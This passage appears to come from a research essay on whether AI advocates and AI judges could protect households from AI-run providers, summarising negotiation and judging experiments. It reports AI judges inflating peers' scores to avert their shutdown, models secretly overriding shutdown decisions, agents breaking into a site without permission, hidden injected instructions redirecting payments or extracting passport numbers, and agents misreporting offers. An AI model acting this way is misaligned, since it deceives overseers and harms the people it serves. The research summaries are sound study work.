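An advocate from an independent company can have divided loyalties too. Suppose a second rival offers an allowance of $800 but pays the advocate's developer a $100 commission for each new family. If the advocate moves a family to that rival, the developer earns $100 once and the family loses $100 every month. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that companies that start by serving users face the same temptations as platforms and may later change direction. The developer might also build the advocate on the provider's own AI model, as GPT-4o users did when they rebuilt their companions through OpenAI's API. The provider could then withdraw the model during a dispute.

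Even if the family pays for its own advocate, the advocate isn't fully independent, because all of the family's money comes from the provider. The provider could cut the family's income by the price of the advocate.

An advocate that is perfectly loyal to one family can also weaken the families as a group. If a company tried to break up a protest with private offers, a loyal advocate would tell its client to accept. To prevent this, families would have to authorise their advocates in advance to reject private deals, as union members do when they let the union bargain for all of them. An advocate might then sometimes act against its client's immediate interest, but with the client's consent.

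### What a legal duty of loyalty would require

Lawyers, trustees and other human agents already owe their clients a duty of loyalty. They generally have to act for the client's benefit in everything the relationship covers. They can't represent the other side, take secret payments or use the client's confidential information for themselves. A client can consent to some conflicts of interest, but only after learning the relevant facts. Courts can make disloyal agents give up their fee and any gains, even if the client can't prove a loss.

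The Ninth Circuit described the Assistant as a tool, and a tool can't owe anybody a duty. The duty would therefore have to bind the company that builds or runs the advocate. In the household's case, that company would have to:

- show the family every suitable offer, including those that pay no commission
- keep the parents' savings, fears and lowest acceptable offer from the provider
- reveal who pays it and whose model it uses
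- refuse to act for the provider in the same dispute, unless the family knowingly agreed
- help the family to move to another advocate, with its records

Some laws and bills partly address this. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 required companies that help people exercise their data rights to act in those people's best interest and to run the service through a separate legal entity. In the United States, the Data Care Act, a bill that Senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018, would forbid online services from using people's data in ways that benefit the service and foreseeably cause those people serious harm. Both mainly cover data, so an advocate could obey them and still argue weakly for the missing $400.

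Kapoor and colleagues suggest that an agent's credential could certify that it meets a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care. Benthall and Shekman, whose work they cite, set out a procedure for designing and auditing such systems. The designer first identifies whom the system serves and what their interests are, then checks that it is loyal to those interests.

A certificate would be easier to trust if testers could measure loyalty well. They could check whether an advocate recommends the $900 offer when a worse one pays commission, or whether it reveals the family's savings when the provider's agent asks. But an advocate that passes these tests might behave differently later. Kapoor and colleagues call making an agent loyal to its user "far from solved". A company can follow every rule about commissions and still sell an advocate that gives in too easily, because nobody knows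 how to train it not to.

Somebody also has to enforce the duty. Today the family could sue the advocate's developer, which has assets and needs customers who trust it. If AI systems come to control or ignore the courts, the threat of a lawsuit will not deter a disloyal advocate any more than it would a disloyal provider.

### An advocate with nothing to threaten

Even a perfectly loyal advocate gives the provider no reason to pay if the provider needs nothing from the family. In Clark and colleagues' game, the advocate makes it easier for the family to complain and move, but it doesn't change the provider's payoffs. A provider that values the family's business at only $20 a month still does better by refusing, however well the advocate argues the appeal. The advocate might find a better offer elsewhere, but there may be none in an economy where no provider needs people.

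This objection is right about a dispute between one family and one provider, but advocates can bring in other parties whom the provider does need. For example, customers with money to spend could tell their advocates once to avoid any company that breaks its promises to families. Kapoor and colleagues propose something similar, that users limit which agents their own agents may deal with. Some people who left ChatGPT have probably returned, but an advocate would keep following the instruction. That would make a boycott easier to sustain, though about 200 million customers might still have to care enough to give that instruction.

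Advocates could also alert other AI systems when a provider breaks a promise. Publishing reliable evidence would make the breach harder to hide, much as Brin's rewards for exposing rivals would. But if other AI systems don't care how providers treat people, the evidence won't change what they do.

Both replies work best while the provider still needs people, which is also when advocates could do the most in their own right. A family with a capable advocate might have noticed years ago that the written promise included no penalty for breaking it. While the provider still wanted customers, millions of advocates could have insisted on a penalty, or on assets that would pay for the treatment if the provider stopped.

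An advocate would face a harder task if the provider were a group of AI systems with no human owner. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such systems to make deals by inspecting one another's designs, which people couldn't do reliably. A capable advocate could do this for the family, but the parents would have no better way of checking the advocate than of checking the provider. The advocate might also do paid work for other AI systems to pay for the treatment. The family would then depend on that work staying valuable and on the advocate continuing to hand over its earnings.

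## Experiments with AI agents that bargain for people

A household's AI advocate will usually bargain against the provider's own agent, and the provider can probably afford a better one. Researchers have begun to measure how much that advantage matters. The experiment closest to ordinary life is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which AI agents traded employees' real belongings in December 2025.

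### A market run by agents

Anthropic recruited 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office and gave each a $100 budget. Its AI model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agents' instructions. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging service, without consulting the people they represented. One agent talked like an exasperated cowboy, as its participant had requested, and another bought its participant a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

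Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, with the same people and goods. Only the deals from one version were carried out, and participants learned which one only after filling in a survey. In that version, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods.

In the market that counted and one other, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Because the assignment was random, a difference in results between the two groups probably came from the model rather than the people or their belongings.

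| Result | With Opus instead of Haiku | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | About 2 more | Very unlikely |
| Chance of selling an item | 7 percentage points higher | Possibly |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Unlikely |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Unlikely |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | Quite possibly |

The median price was $12 and the average about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly an eighth of the average price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. In another, Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and let the buyer talk it down to $35. Opus asked $60 for the ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed.

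The price estimates compare sales of the same item, but the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic warns that if Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates may overstate its effect on prices. This distinction would matter less to the person Opus represented, who would benefit as much from a better buyer as from better haggling.

When an Opus seller faced a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, about 30% more than the $18.63 average between two Opus agents. This gap probably overstates how much a weaker agent costs a buyer, because when Anthropic compared sales of the same items, a weaker buying agent added only $2.45 to the price. The rest of the $5.55 gap may come from differences in what people bought, or Opus may have been especially good at bargaining with Haiku.

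### Losses that people don't notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Haiku scored 4.06 on average and deals made by Opus scored 4.05. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. That split could easily be chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out that some people noticed a difference.

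These participants could compare four sets of results side by side. Most people would see only their own agent's deal, so a loss would be even harder to notice.

A person who doesn't notice a loss has no reason to leave or complain. Hirschman's account and Clark and colleagues' game both start with people who know they have lost something. The household noticed the cut because it could compare the $600 it received with a written promise of $1,000.

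Suppose the provider had promised only "appropriate" medical support, and the two sides' agents settled the amount every January. A strong agent might get the family $1,000 a month and a weaker one $880, about the same proportional loss as Haiku's buyers had. The parents would see a polite negotiation and a signed agreement, so they would not protest. Across ten million households, the provider would save $1.2 billion a month.

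An agent's own reports might mislead its client. In a set of tests in *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), one model asked its client to approve an amount in 27% of negotiations when the other side hadn't offered it. The other 16 models did so in at most 7%. Some of these requests were for permission to make a counter-offer, but a client who mistook one for a real offer would be deciding on false information.

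Anthropic could detect the loss in Project Deal because it ran the same market several times with different models. Households could get similar evidence by pooling their results. If thousands of similar households averaged $880 with one advocate and $1,000 with another, the difference would be obvious. The provider could try to prevent such comparisons by making each household keep its settlement confidential.

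### Overspending and accepting the first offer

Simulated markets have shown more dramatic failures. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over real products, including phones, cars and homes. Both agents had the retail price. The buyer's agent also had its client's budget, and the seller's agent had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At that lowest budget, the buyer's agent was supposed to walk away.

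Two agents running DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, agreed on an average discount of 6.1% from the retail price. When GPT-3.5, a much older model, replaced DeepSeek-R1 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%. Weaker buyers spent 1% to 2% more in total, while weak sellers facing DeepSeek-R1 took in 7% to 14% less. The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate the spending figures. The discounts are a better guide to ordinary purchases.

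Some agents also exceeded their clients' budgets. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, did so in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, though the rate was below 3% for most of the stronger models. This happened when budgets were tight, so it would hurt poor clients most. When budgets were large, several agents told the seller how much they could spend, and the seller then asked for more than the retail price and got it. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, even though they were instructed to get the lowest one.

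The crudest of these errors seem to disappear as models improve. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a test of bargaining in supply chains, the weakest group of models accepted money-losing contracts in 22.4% of cases, the middle group in 0.6%, and the most capable group in none. But an agent that avoids losing money can still get a poor deal.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could find a good deal among many. In the larger of its markets, 100 assistants each represented one customer looking for a meal or a contractor, and 300 agents represented businesses. A purchase had value only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and its value rose as the price fell. When the researchers gave assistants the three best-matching businesses, the strongest models came close to the best possible result.

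The assistants did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most assistants contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. They also favored the first offer to arrive, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this preference gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones.

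The household's provider would have this advantage automatically. Its agent could offer $650 within a second of receiving the family's appeal, before the rival had checked whether it could treat the daughter. An advocate with the same habit would accept and never see the $900 offer. The habit might be easy to correct in this case, for instance by requiring the advocate to wait a week and collect three offers, but that wouldn't help much if the offers were bad.

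Some businesses in the simulation also tried to manipulate the assistants with fake awards, false claims that competitors' food was contaminated, or hidden text disguised as a system instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. Hidden instructions could often make GPT-4o and two small open-weight models send every payment to the dishonest business.

### A competent agent can still get a bad deal

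Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested how much of the available gain four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, captured for their users. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, any price in between benefits both. A buyer's agent scores 1 for settling at $60 and 0 for settling at $100. The agents closed nearly every deal, but all four models scored at or close to 0.

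GPT-4.1 mostly accepted bad offers without trying to improve them. The three newer models usually gathered information and made counter-offers, but still got poor deals in about 90% of cases. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the seller in every negotiation, so using the same model as the other side didn't guarantee an equal split. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, which may have raised the final price. Telling the agents to fight harder for their clients improved GPT-5.4's score the most, but only by 0.12.

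*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found almost the opposite. It tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in bargaining where one side knew more than the other. When only the seller had the extra information, buyers captured more of the gain than sellers did with all five models, and well over half of it with the two Claude models. Economic theory predicts that a seller who knows more will do better.

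Results this far apart suggest that a test's design strongly affects who wins, and that today's general-purpose models don't always exploit an advantage. A provider with $4 billion a month at stake could train its agent to exploit every advantage it has, so current experiments may understate what the household would lose.

### Negotiating with insurers and hospitals

Liu's tests come closest to the household's dispute. They contain 1,764 short negotiations, many with institutions such as insurers, hospital billing departments and landlords. The AI agent is told the least its client will accept, which decisions it must check with the client, and some facts it should keep private. The other side follows a script that is harsher than most AI negotiators. It pays more if the agent provides the right evidence or appeals to someone more senior. If the agent reveals the client's limit, the other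 side offers exactly that amount and will not raise it.

An agent succeeds if it reaches the right outcome without accepting too little, exceeding its authority or leaking confidential information. Seventeen open-weight models had success rates between 6% and 75%. A simple program succeeded 92% of the time by following fixed rules, which used some knowledge of how Liu had built the scenarios. The models often reached agreements, but 48% of these involved at least one breach of duty.

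Models most often leaked their client's limit, revealing it in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one dispute over an internet bill, the company offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but added that its client would complain to regulators unless she got at least $145, and she got $145. When Liu made the rule-following program state its client's limit in one extra sentence, the client's gain fell from 70% of the best achievable amount to zero.

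The household's advocate could make the same mistake while trying to sound tough. If it wrote that the family would leave over any allowance below $850, that sentence could cost them $150 of the $1,000 allowance every month, even though the advocate was loyal and the threat was real.

Pressure from the scripted companies also worked on the agents. Some companies falsely claimed that their offer was final and that no appeal existed, and the agents appealed in only 56% of these cases. Others hid an instruction in their messages, such as a fake compliance check that required a passport number. Depending on the model, agents obeyed in 5% to 57% of cases, and one model gave out its client's passport number and home address.

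These results probably understate how well the best advocates now available can bargain. Liu didn't test the leading closed models, and limited or switched off the reasoning that many of the tested models can do before they answer. But the models a family could run at home are small open-weight ones, so the family might have to choose between a more independent advocate and one that bargains better.

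### Better instructions, better models or more human control

The instructions people gave their agents made little difference in Project Deal. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) reported a larger follow-up, in which employees in six offices had agents trade books for them. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

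Other evidence suggests that instructions matter more. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for their own negotiating agents. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly, which suggests that some people were much better at instructing an agent than others. If so, households would still bargain unequally even if each had a free AI advocate.

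Project Swap also found that agents got worse results mainly because they knew too little about their clients. After a five-minute chat, an agent could predict which of two books its client would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The household's advocate would need to know far more, such as whether the parents would accept a longer journey to a clinic in return for a larger allowance. The provider might already know this from its records.

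It is unclear how much a better advocate can achieve when the other side's agent is also good. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, changing the seller's model affected prices much more than changing the buyer's. The average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller, and by 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), by contrast, 18 models ran a simulated shop and bought stock from suppliers, and the buyer's model mattered more than which supplier it faced. Those suppliers followed six set patterns of behaviour, which may differ less than competing AI models do.

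People could also keep more control over the bargaining, but they may gain less from it. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the chips differently, so a good trade benefited both sides. In one game an AI adviser suggested moves, in another an AI commented on the player's own ideas for moves, and in a third an AI could play for them. The adviser was the most popular, preferred by 44% of players, while only 19% preferred the AI that could play for them. Yet groups earned significantly more only with the AI that could play for them, because players who received advice often ignored or weakened the adviser's best proposals.

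In the same experiment, players who delegated to the AI also raised gains by 21.6% for those who didn't, because the AI found trades that both sides wanted. The household's dispute leaves less room for such trades, since every dollar restored to the allowance comes from the provider.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two proposals for protecting people with weak agents. One is to give everyone a basic agent of decent quality, and the other is to restrict agents to dealing with others of similar ability. The second could work in a market with many sellers, where a buyer can avoid those with the strongest agents. The household can't avoid its provider's agent, because the provider holds the allowance, so somebody would have to force the provider to use a weaker agent.

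### Agents that bargain for many people

Ten million households would be in a stronger position if their AI advocates bargained together, but there appear to be no published experiments in which AI agents jointly negotiate for a large group of people. Each of the 100 assistants in Bansal and colleagues' market worked for one customer, and the researchers didn't test whether the assistants could organise a boycott of a dishonest business.

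No one seems to have tested a consumer's advocate against the agent that a large company actually uses, when that agent has access to the company's records on the consumer. In the existing tests, the stronger opponent is either a general-purpose model or a script.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when one gives another a clearly defined task, but struggle as equals with separate goals and no leader. Anthropic's experiments with large groups of Claude agents produced coordination failures, collusion and sabotage. Advocates for different families would be equals with separate goals. They might do better if they appointed one agent to lead, but every family would then have to trust that agent.

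A useful experiment would give a hundred agents the same complaint against one provider and let the provider make secret offers to some of them. Researchers could then measure how many agents keep to a joint demand when their own client would gain by leaving the group. They could also test whether more agents keep to it when clients authorise them in advance to refuse private deals.

### What bargaining skill can't change

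Project Deal's participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues they would meet again, and one told their agent that it was important to seem nice and not haggle. Their budgets were only $100, and people might instruct or supervise an agent more carefully if it were negotiating a child's medical care. Claude models also represented both buyers and sellers, and they may share habits that other models lack. But *The Automated but Risky Game* found that stronger agents also had an advantage when the models came from several developers, so the effect isn't limited to Claude.

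A bigger difference from the household's position is that everyone in Project Deal had something to trade. A seller who got no good offer still had the snowboard, and a buyer still had the money, so each could tolerate ending without a deal. Each agent was trying to get a larger share of a gain that both sides could see.

The figures from Clark and colleagues' game show when the household would have such a gain to share. The family would leave for anything below $850, the value of the rival's offer after moving costs. The most the provider would pay to keep them depends on what their staying is worth to it. (As before, that value already takes account of the $600 it still pays.)

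| Monthly value to the provider of the family staying | Most it would pay | Least the family would accept | Room to bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 | $1,300 | $850 | $450 |
| $20 | $620 | $850 | None |
| −$600 | $0 | $850 | None |

In the first row, a good advocate could be worth hundreds of dollars a month. In the other two rows, even the best advocate could only help the family move to the rival.

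If the rival withdrew its offer, the family would accept almost any amount. A provider that valued their staying at $20 might then settle for anything from almost nothing to $620, so the quality of the family's agent would matter a great deal. A provider that valued it at −$600 would pay nothing, whichever agent the family used.

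## Experiments in which AI systems judge and punish other AI systems

If a provider would rather lose the family than pay for the daughter's treatment, the family's advocate has no leverage, however well it bargains. Another AI system might protect them, but only if it noticed the cut, judged the dispute without favouring the provider, was inclined to act for people, and could make the provider lose something.

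A failure at any of these stages makes punishment less likely. If the enforcer notices 80% of cuts, reaches the right verdict on 90% of those, and acts on half of its correct verdicts, a provider that cuts an allowance faces a 36% chance of punishment. To deter a cut that saves the provider $400 a month, the punishment would have to cost it more than about $1,100 a month, and no punishment would be large enough if the enforcer never acted for people.

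Most of the evidence comes from AI models that grade the work of other models, a role researchers call a judge. Companies use them because human graders are slower and cost more. A judge usually decides whether an answer is correct or safe, which is simpler than deciding whether a provider has broken a contract.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

The family could appeal to several AI judges from different companies, in case one notices what another missed. This helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. Models from the same company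 shared more mistakes, but so did highly accurate models from different companies.

An AI judge can't correct a mistake that it shares with the model it is judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, weaker models scored too high because any wrong answer that matched the judge's counted as correct. The scores were often most inflated for models from the judge's own company.

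They also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interviews. With language models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuited to the job, so the agreement wasn't all error. But if one AI judge considered a family's medical claim weak, nearly all the others might too.

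Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are after allowing for their accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they will match on 82% by chance. The basic formula compares the extra agreement with the most there could be:

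similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models matched on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also accounts for which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate. Across 130 models, the researchers also found that more capable models made mistakes more like one another's.

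Studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel of AI judges is equivalent to, using the formula n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families and found a correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same question. The questions asked how two sentences relate, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a few of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

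More capable models still make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% if their errors had been unrelated.

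Adding weaker judges to a panel can help, because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. This mixed panel was slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone on the general test, but it scored higher on a harder test about the safety of answers, with 71.3% against 68%. A household might therefore want a few cheap, unusual models on its panel, particularly in a dispute over something as uncertain as whether a treatment is necessary.

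In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), two AI judges that differed only in the model they used gave different verdicts on 36.5% of ambiguous items. Such disagreement would be useful to a panel, but a provider that could choose a single judge for all its disputes could pick a favourable one.

### A preference for AI-written text

The parents might write their own complaint while the provider's AI writes the reply. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) studied a related disadvantage by giving five AI models pairs of descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and the other by an AI model. The models had to choose one of the two items in each pair.

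The models preferred products described by GPT-4, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. These figures are from *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), which rebuilt the published results from the original data.

One explanation is that AI writes better descriptions. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered critics that the human texts were real, such as product listings from shopping sites and abstracts by the papers' own authors. Quality may still explain some of the results for research papers, because human evaluators in the study's 2024 version also chose GPT-4's abstracts 60% of the time. But they usually preferred the human product descriptions, so a bias in the models is a more likely explanation for the product results.

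Żatuchin then tested whether each model favoured its own writing. Across nearly 22,000 choices, a model picked its own text about two percentage points more often than its general preferences would predict, which could easily be chance. The study was large enough that a self-preference of more than about four points is unlikely. The models seem to share a general preference for AI-written text rather than each favouring its own.

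This is fairly good news for a household with an advocate. A judge running on the same model as the provider's agent wouldn't necessarily side with it, and the advocate could write the complaint in a style that AI judges favor. A household without an advocate would be worse off, even if its case was just as strong. These results come from older models choosing between products, papers and films, so newer models judging a legal dispute could behave differently.

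In the runs where the data show it, the order of the descriptions alone decided a median of 40% of the choices. Some models usually chose the first description and others the second. An AI tribunal could correct for this by judging every case in both orders and reviewing those where the verdict changed.

### Lenient judges

AI judges often accept work that AI agents haven't done. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of agents operating computers. The judges wrongly accepted three failures for every success they wrongly rejected. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The judges relied more on the agent's own account than on screenshots, so they tended to miss failures that ended with a claim of success.

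The household's provider could exploit this simply by having its agent end its monthly report with a statement that it had paid every family in full. A judge that read the report without checking the family's bank records might find no offence.

Whoever writes the judge's instructions also affects how strict it is. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the rate of lenient verdicts fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Households would therefore need a say in the instructions as well as the choice of judge.

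A judge may also become more lenient when told how its verdict will affect the system it is judging. In *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), three models labeled the same answers as safe or unsafe several times, with only one sentence of their instructions changed. That sentence stated that low scores would lead to retraining, that low scores would lead to permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to release to millions of users. The table shows how often the judges flagged subtly harmful answers.

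| Judge | No consequence | Retraining | Shutdown | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

All three judges became more lenient in every condition. Leniency increased most when a high score meant release to the public, although concern for the public should have made the judges stricter. DeepSeek-R1 never mentioned the consequences in its written reasoning, so a person reading that reasoning would not have known that they affected its judgments. Each percentage rests on about 150 answers, too few to say which consequence had the greatest effect. But retraining produced at least as much leniency as shutdown, so these results are no evidence that judges would enforce a mild sanction more readily than a severe one.

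The prospect of shutdown made little difference when the offence was clear. The three judges flagged 96%, 73.5% and 86.7% of overtly harmful answers when no consequence was attached, and 92%, about 73% and 89.4% when shutdown was at stake. The provider's cut from a promised $1,000 to $600 is a clear offence, but the provider could make it a borderline case by calling part of the treatment unnecessary. These judges were much less reliable on borderline cases.

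### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

The most discussed evidence about the preferences of AI judges comes from *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026). The study tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7. Each model worked for a fictional company and had to assess another AI agent, its "peer". The model learned how the two had worked together in the past and that a poor assessment would lead to the peer's shutdown, but nobody asked it to protect the peer.

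*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the scoring task. The judge marks 20 of the peer's answers against a benchmark, and the company retires the peer if its score falls below a threshold. The researchers chose answers that should fail. In another version, the peer has lost money for a year, and the company's rules require a grade of C and shutdown. The researchers check whether the judge gives a better score than the work deserves.

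Some AI judges scored their peers leniently. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct, and wrote that this would lift its peer above the threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly, arguing that its peer deserved an appeals process. In other tests, models protected their peers through more serious misconduct. Potter and colleagues give rates of up to 99%, but these figures cover all the kinds of misconduct in the study, so they don't show how often judges scored leniently.

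The replication tested five of the models and also found that judges favoured their peers, most of all those with a good history. The exact rates are less certain because the replication's results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When the original researchers ran that model again, their results had changed too.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that the researchers suggested the cause might be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Solidarity among AI systems would be very bad for the household, because every possible enforcer would side with the provider. But the models may also have been playing a role, copying patterns in human writing, or applying too broadly what they had learned about avoiding harm.

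The replication offers the best evidence against solidarity among AI systems. It kept the task and the working history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the judges protected AI peers no more than they protected people. They seem to have been reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI.

Models also respond very differently to shutdown decisions. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, presented such decisions to GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. The models showed three patterns: secretly overriding the decision, refusing on ethical grounds, and complying fully. If some models comply and others don't, people could choose compliant ones as enforcers, provided people still control that choice.

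Even without solidarity, loyalty to colleagues could harm the household. The provider's AI and the chip maker's AI might have worked together for years, while the family would be strangers to both. But nobody was hurt when the judges in these experiments were lenient. The models weighed a colleague's survival only against an instruction to grade accurately, not against a child's medical care, which might matter to them much more.

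### Will an AI system report an offender?

Experiments on reporting are less discouraging. In Gupta and colleagues' study, the judges that flagged most of the overtly harmful answers were judging other AI models' text, and most of them kept flagging such answers when it appeared that this would lead to a shutdown.

A model may also act for victims who haven't asked it to. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 described tests in which the model found serious wrongdoing, such as faked safety data from a drug trial. When it had email access and instructions to act boldly, it sometimes wrote to regulators or journalists. The offenders were people, and the potential victims were patients it had never dealt with. This is close to what the household needs, but the instructions encouraged the model to act, and it could have accused an innocent person.

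However, AI agents have also cooperated in wrongdoing outside experiments. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* reports that AI agents inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents had built a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. They shared a task, so the incident isn't evidence that AI agents would cover for an unrelated system that had cheated people.

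The models in these tests had very little to lose by reporting. A chip maker that exposed the provider could lose a customer, and a model that will send a report by email in a test might not do so if it meant giving up a fifth of its income. To find out, researchers need experiments in which agents have something of their own to lose.

### Reputation among AI agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, describes an early game experiment. In its donor game, an agent could give some of its resources to another agent, which received twice the amount given. Agents met different partners and could see how a partner had recently behaved, so they could refuse to help the selfish ones. The more successful agents survived into the next generation, and new agents could learn from their strategies.

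In experiments by Vallinder and Hughes, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. When agents could also pay to destroy some of another agent's resources, the Claude groups earned still more, but the other two models gained nothing. Results also varied between runs with the same model, so small chance differences at the start may determine whether a group learns to cooperate.

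More capable models don't necessarily enforce rules better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had language models play a public goods game, where everyone benefits from a shared fund but each agent earns more by letting others pay into it. Agents could join an institution whose members paid to reward contributors or punish free riders. Some ordinary language models kept cooperation high, but OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, did much worse. All these models are now old, and current ones may play differently.

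Neither game included people, so an agent could damage its reputation only by failing other agents. The results support Kandori's theory that a community of strangers can punish cheats, but they do not show whether AI systems would treat someone who cheats a household as a cheat.

The peer-preservation experiments also gave each peer a kind of reputation, a trust score out of 10 based on how well it had worked with the judge (9.5 for a good peer, 5.2 for a neutral one and 2.1 for a bad one). The judge did more to protect peers with good scores from an honest assessment. Similarly, if the household's provider always paid its AI suppliers on time, its reputation among them could protect it from punishment for what it did to families.

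Researchers could add people to the donor game fairly easily. Each agent could owe a monthly allowance to a person who had nothing to give in return, and its record could show whether it had paid. If other agents gave less to agents that hadn't paid, this would support Assadi's view that AI systems might take it as a warning when another system cheats people. If they ignored the record, it would support Yudkowsky and Soares. An encouraging result would still be hard to interpret, because today's models have learned from human writing that cheating the weak is wrong, and later systems with other training might not punish it.

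### When the monitors may also be offenders

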